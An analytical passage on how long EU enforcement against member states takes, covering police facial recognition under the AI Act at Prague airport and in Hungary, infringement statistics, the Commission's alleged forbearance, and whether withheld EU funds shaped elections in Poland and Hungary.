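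Regulators need staff as well as independence. Submissions to the Czech data protection office rose by more than 68% in 2025, and the office warned that cases against organisations with far greater resources sometimes made it miss legal deadlines in other cases. It completed 13 data protection inspections that year, including the one at the airport.

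## How long enforcement took and what ended the defiance

Police at Prague airport switched off their live recognition system 180 days after the AI Act's ban began to apply, without any formal step by the EU. In every dispute below where the EU obtained a binding order or decision, getting it took more than 180 days, and several governments then ignored it.

| Case | Offending act | First formal EU step | First binding order or judgment | Money at stake | Compliance | What came just before |
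|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary: data protection commissioner removed | Jan 2012 | Jan 2012 | Apr 2014 | None | He never returned | – |
| Many states: blanket phone data retention | Laws kept after Apr 2014 | None | Dec 2016 | None | Mostly not yet | – |
| Hungary: asylum rules | 2015–2017 | Dec 2015 | Dec 2020 | €1.1 billion in fines so far, plus withheld funds | Not yet | – |
| Poland: Białowieża logging | Mar 2016 | June 2016 | July 2017 | €100,000 a day, threatened | Winter 2017–18 | Threat of a fine, then a new minister |
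| Poland: Supreme Court judges | Dec 2017 | July 2018 | Oct 2018 | None | Late 2018 | Interim order |
| Poland: disciplining of judges | Dec 2019 | Apr 2020 | July 2021 | €556 million in fines, plus withheld recovery money | In part, July 2022 | Fines and withheld money |
| Poland: Turów mine | Mar 2020 | Sept 2020 | May 2021 | €68.5 million in fines | Never; settled Feb 2022 | Payment to the Czech Republic |
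| Hungary: LGBT content law | June 2021 | July 2021 | Apr 2026 | Part of the withheld cohesion money | Oct 2026 | Election, then judgment |
| Hungary: corruption and EU funds | Before 2022 | Apr 2022 | Dec 2022 (Council decision) | €6.3 billion | Oct 2026 | Election |
| Hungary: independence of the courts | From 2011 | Dec 2022 | Dec 2022 (Commission decision) | €10.2 billion | 2023, disputed | Withheld money |
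| Czech Republic: Prague airport | Feb 2025 | None | None | None | Aug 2025 | National inspection and a new Czech law |
| Hungary: Act III | Mar 2025 | None | None | None | Face-matching rule apparently still in force | – |

The quickest court order, which reinstated Poland's Supreme Court judges, came 315 days after Poland adopted the law. The Court of Justice took 17 of those days, and 7 of the 489 days in the Białowieża case. Almost all the delay came earlier, while the Commission was deciding whether to act or exchanging letters with Warsaw.

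Hungary's Act III began to apply 28 days after parliament adopted it, and the Budapest march took place 102 days after the vote. If the Commission had written to Hungary on the day of the vote and allowed the usual two months, Hungary's reply would have been due on 18 May, 33 days after the face-matching rules began to apply.

Enforcement can take years even when the Commission sends its first letter promptly. The Commission wrote to Hungary within a month over both the data protection commissioner and the LGBT content law, but the judgment came more than two years after the offending act in the first case and almost five years after it in the second. Klubrádió, a Hungarian radio station critical of Orbán, lost its frequency in February 2021. Wahl records that the Court ruled in February 2026 that the refusal to renew the station's licence was unlawful.

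Police may have used face matching at the 2025 marches. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary: New Government Needs to Restore Rule of Law* (2026) states that they used facial recognition at both Budapest and Pécs Pride, though they fined nobody. It gives no source for this and does not specify when police ran the searches, so it remains unclear whether any matching was live.

### The ordinary record

Most disputes between the Commission and a member state end without reaching the Court. In 2025 the Commission opened 552 infringement procedures, closed 554 and referred 71 cases to the Court (Bonini, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*, 2026). In one regular round of decisions in July 2026, it closed 48 cases because the states had solved the problem (European Commission, 2026). The latest annual overview, which runs to the end of July 2026, covers action against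 some 2,000 breaches (The Brussels Times, *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued*, 2026).

According to a Commission communication of April 2026, available from the Council of the EU, two thirds of cases end after the first letter and about 95% end before referral to court. The cases closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly a fifth had lasted more than five. The Commission wins about nine in ten of the cases it takes to court.

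The 95% figure may be somewhat too high, since the 71 referrals in 2025 equal 13% of the cases opened that year. Part of the gap may come from states that comply after the Commission announces a referral but before it files the case.

The best data come from the European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024), which covers 9,051 cases that the Commission opened between 2012 and 2023. The Commission had closed 7,653 of them by the end of that period.

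| Last stage reached | Cases closed | Average years to closure |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | 5,645 | 1.2 |
| Reasoned opinion | 1,743 | 2.3 |
| Referral to the Court | 165 | 2.5 |
| First judgment | 87 | 4.7 |
| New letter after the judgment | 13 | 6 |
| Second referral or second judgment | 0 | – |

These averages understate how long stubborn cases last, because they leave out the 1,398 cases still open at the end of 2023. One was the Hungarian asylum case, which had been open for eight years.

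The total also mixes two very different kinds of case. The Commission opened 5,902 of the 9,051 automatically because a state had missed the deadline for putting a directive into national law. Only 1.8% of the closed cases in this group reached the Court, compared with 7.5% of the closed cases that began with a complaint or the Commission's own inquiries. Nearly 30% of the cases in the second group were still open. An action over Article 5 of the AI Act would belong to this slower group, since the Act is a regulation, not a directive.

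The Commission aims to close such cases or refer them to the Court within three years of the first letter. In 2023 it took 3.3 years on average and missed the target in almost half of cases. After receiving a complaint, the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office, took about two years on average to send a first letter or close the complaint, longer than any other department the auditors compared. At that pace, someone who complained about face matching in June 2025 would wait until mid-2027 for either.

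After the Court of Justice ruled against them in single market cases, member states took an average of 64 months to comply, according to European Commission figures for December 2025. That was twice as long as five years earlier. Only Malta, Slovakia and Poland met the 18-month target. Poland had openly defied the Court over its judges, so a government's conduct in one famous dispute can be a poor guide to how it treats EU law in general.

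Fines have a mixed record. By the end of 2023 the Court had fined states in 47 cases. In 31 of them the state changed its law, on average 1.3 years after the fine. In the other 16 the breach continued, and in 13 of these the state had been paying for more than three years. The Commission told the auditors that many of these breaches take years to fix because they require new infrastructure, such as sewage works. Hungary would only have to change its rules to end its asylum breach, yet its fine has run for two and a half years.

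### Why the famous cases mislead

The disputes in the first table are a small and unusual sample. Governments settle most cases at the letter stage because the breach came from a missed deadline, a drafting error or an overworked ministry, and they lose little by complying. The cases that reach the Court are mostly those in which a government has already refused twice to comply. The Commission gets its way in the great majority of the cases it opens, so Turów and the Hungarian asylum rules make EU enforcement look much less effective than it is.

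It would also be wrong to apply the 95% figure to a government like Orbán's, because it describes states that mostly want to comply. The record of ordinary cases suggests that a letter from the Commission to the Czech government about the airport cameras would probably have been enough, since the Czech police were willing to ask a court for permission. A government that uses face matching to frighten marchers wants the effect that the law forbids, so the contested cases are a better guide to how it would respond.

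### Does the Commission sue too rarely?

All these figures describe cases the Commission chose to open. *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone, 2022) found that the Commission opens far fewer than it used to. First letters rose from 95 in 1978 to 1,952 in 2004, then fell by 67% to 643 in 2018, although thirteen countries had joined the EU since the start of 2004. Referrals to the Court fell by 87% between 2004 and 2018.

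States had apparently not become more law-abiding. Complaints to the Commission reached record levels after 2004, and national courts sent more questions about EU law to the Court of Justice.

Political scientists Kelemen and Pavone attribute the fall to "forbearance", a deliberate choice not to enforce the law. The Commission polices the member states, but it also needs their governments to adopt the laws it proposes. In 24 interviews, 17 of them with Commission insiders, they heard that national leaders used summits to complain to José Manuel Barroso, the Commission's president from 2004, about cases against their countries. One official recalled that Barroso brought his infringement briefings in a wheeled pilot's case.

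Barroso brought enforcement under closer political control. From 2008, officials generally had to try EU Pilot, an informal dialogue with the government concerned, before opening a formal case. Most of the staff who handled infringements opposed this. Some stopped putting much work into new cases because so many ended in a private understanding with a national government.

The Commission replies that it solves more problems without litigation and, since 2017, has concentrated on the most serious breaches. It reported that 76% of its informal dialogues succeeded in 2025. The auditors found a similar rate, 74%, for 2012 to 2023. But they found that the average dialogue closed in 2023 had taken more than two years, and that the Commission caused most of the delay. On average, governments answered its questions in about nine weeks, while the Commission took 64 weeks to assess their answers.

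Kelemen and Pavone see no sign that the Commission really shifted its effort to serious cases. The Court gives important cases to larger panels of judges, but the panels in infringement cases did not grow after 2004. The Commission's success rate did not rise either. Neither test is very strong, because panel size also depends on how difficult the legal question is, and a success rate of 90% leaves little room for improvement.

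Other researchers dispute why the Commission relaxed its supervision, or whether it did. In *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022) question both the decline in supervision and the claim that the Commission's double role is the system's main weakness. Condinanzi also coordinates the Italian office that resolves infringement cases, so he knows the informal process well but works for one of the governments that benefit from it. Hofmann argues that the Commission has deliberately made it easier for people to enforce EU law through national courts. Kelemen and Pavone reply that enforcement by the Commission and enforcement through national courts grew side by side before 2004, so one did not replace the other. In any case, the organisers of Pride could not use the national route, because Hungary's supreme court refused to refer their questions.

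Scheppele (2023), in *Treaties Without a Guardian*, sides with Kelemen and Pavone and calls the Commission's record on the rule of law "spotty at best". In the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026), MEPs also criticise the Commission's reluctance to go to court, even over clear and persistent breaches, and its failure to publish its criteria for choosing cases. They regret that it issued no annual enforcement report for 2024, breaking a practice dating from 1983.

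Litigation has since recovered somewhat. The Commission made 34 referrals in 2016, 82 in 2023, according to DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits to people*, and 71 in 2025. The number of new cases is still less than a third of the 2004 level, so the decline that Kelemen and Pavone describe has lasted. Their account of the motive is persuasive for Barroso's presidency, which ended in 2014, but it rests on interviews and is harder to extend to 2025.

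Forbearance also fits Act III badly. When parliament adopted the law, the Commission was already suing Hungary over LGBT content, Klubrádió and the Sovereignty Protection Office, so it was hardly afraid of offending Orbán. A simpler explanation is that it lacked information about how police would use the system. Forbearance could still have played a part if the Commission was worried about other governments. A judgment on police facial recognition would bind France and the other states that had fought for wide security exemptions in the AI Act, and the Commission needs their votes.

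In the April 2026 communication, the Commission said it would rarely give governments extra time to answer a first letter, would try to clear cases open for more than five years, and would ask the Court for higher fines. It is also developing an online tool through which states will report measures that EU regulations require, such as the appointment of regulators, which could make it easier to spot states that have not appointed AI authorities. But the eleven areas where the Commission plans to investigate states more actively all concern the single market, and the faster timetable for second letters applies only to directives.

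### What governments conceded while still in office

Law and Justice in Poland and Orbán's government in Hungary both gave way several times before voters removed them:

- Poland withdrew the heavy machinery from Białowieża in the winter of 2017–18, after the Court threatened a daily fine.
- Poland reinstated its Supreme Court judges in late 2018, after an interim order.
- Hungary closed its transit zones for asylum seekers in May 2020, a week after the Court ruled that keeping people there amounted to detention.
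- Hungary repealed a 2017 law on civil society groups with foreign funding in May 2021, eleven months after the Court had condemned it.
- Poland abolished the Disciplinary Chamber in July 2022, while it owed €1 million a day and was waiting for recovery money.
- Hungary created the Integrity Authority in 2022 and strengthened the National Judicial Council in 2023 to unblock EU funds.

The EU had asked for something specific each time, and an outsider could easily check whether the government had done it. Five of the six concessions followed a court order or judgment within about a year. Withheld money also helped end the Disciplinary Chamber and was the main pressure behind Hungary's reforms of 2022 and 2023.

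Several of these concessions changed less than they seemed to. Poland replaced the Disciplinary Chamber with another body. Hungary kept most asylum seekers out by sending them to its embassies, and in 2023 it set up the Sovereignty Protection Office, which could investigate the same civil society groups as the repealed law and many other people. EU pressure could make a government drop a particular measure, but a government that still wanted the underlying policy often looked for another way to pursue it.

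### Did EU pressure decide the elections?

The largest reversals followed changes of government. Poland's opposition won a majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk's plan for the courts persuaded the Commission to release money and end the Article 7 case within months. In Hungary, the Pride ban, the content law and the asylum rules were still in force when the opposition party Tisza won 141 of 199 seats on 12 April 2026. By mid-October the prosecutions of march organisers had ended, parliament had voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions, and Hungary had joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office.

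If EU pressure helped bring about these elections, it deserves some credit for what followed. Money is the most plausible link. The €16.4 billion that von der Leyen and Magyar agreed on in May 2026 comes to about €1,700 per Hungarian, whereas the asylum fine costs about €38 per person a year. Magyar campaigned on recovering the funds, as Tusk had done in Poland. An opposition leader could plausibly tell voters that Brussels would pay a new government but not the old one. Orbán evidently thought the money mattered too, since he used his Council vetoes to try to obtain it.

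But election results did not closely track the withholding of EU funds. Orbán, who regularly campaigned against Brussels, won another two-thirds majority in April 2022, when the Commission had been holding up Hungary's recovery plan for almost a year. In Poland, Law and Justice still came first in 2023 with about 35% of the vote, but lost power because the opposition parties together had more seats. Abortion and high prices were major issues in that election. Magyar became a serious challenger to Orbán only after a scandal in February 2024 over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. By then the EU had been withholding most of Hungary's funds for more than a year, and no strong opposition had emerged.

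Corruption makes the effect of the freeze still harder to isolate. It was the EU's main reason for suspending the €6.3 billion, but Hungarians could see for themselves how public contracts made the government's friends rich. A voter angry about corruption might have chosen Tisza whether or not the EU had frozen anything. Researchers could test the effect by checking whether Orbán lost more support in towns that depended heavily on EU projects than in similar towns that did not. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to think that the frozen money strengthened the opposition's case in both countries, but Tisza's two-thirds majority suggests that Orbán would probably have lost without the freeze.

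A new government does not automatically end a breach, either. Magyar has kept the asylum rules that cost Hungary €1 million a day, and the face-matching rule also appears to remain in force. In Poland, presidents allied with Law and Justice blocked much of the effort to repair the courts.

Elections also come at fixed times, regardless of when a breach begins. Hungarians voted 390 days after parliament adopted Act III, long before the Court could have ruled on it at the pace of the LGBT content case. If Orbán had passed the same law just after winning in 2022, voters would have waited almost four years for the next election.
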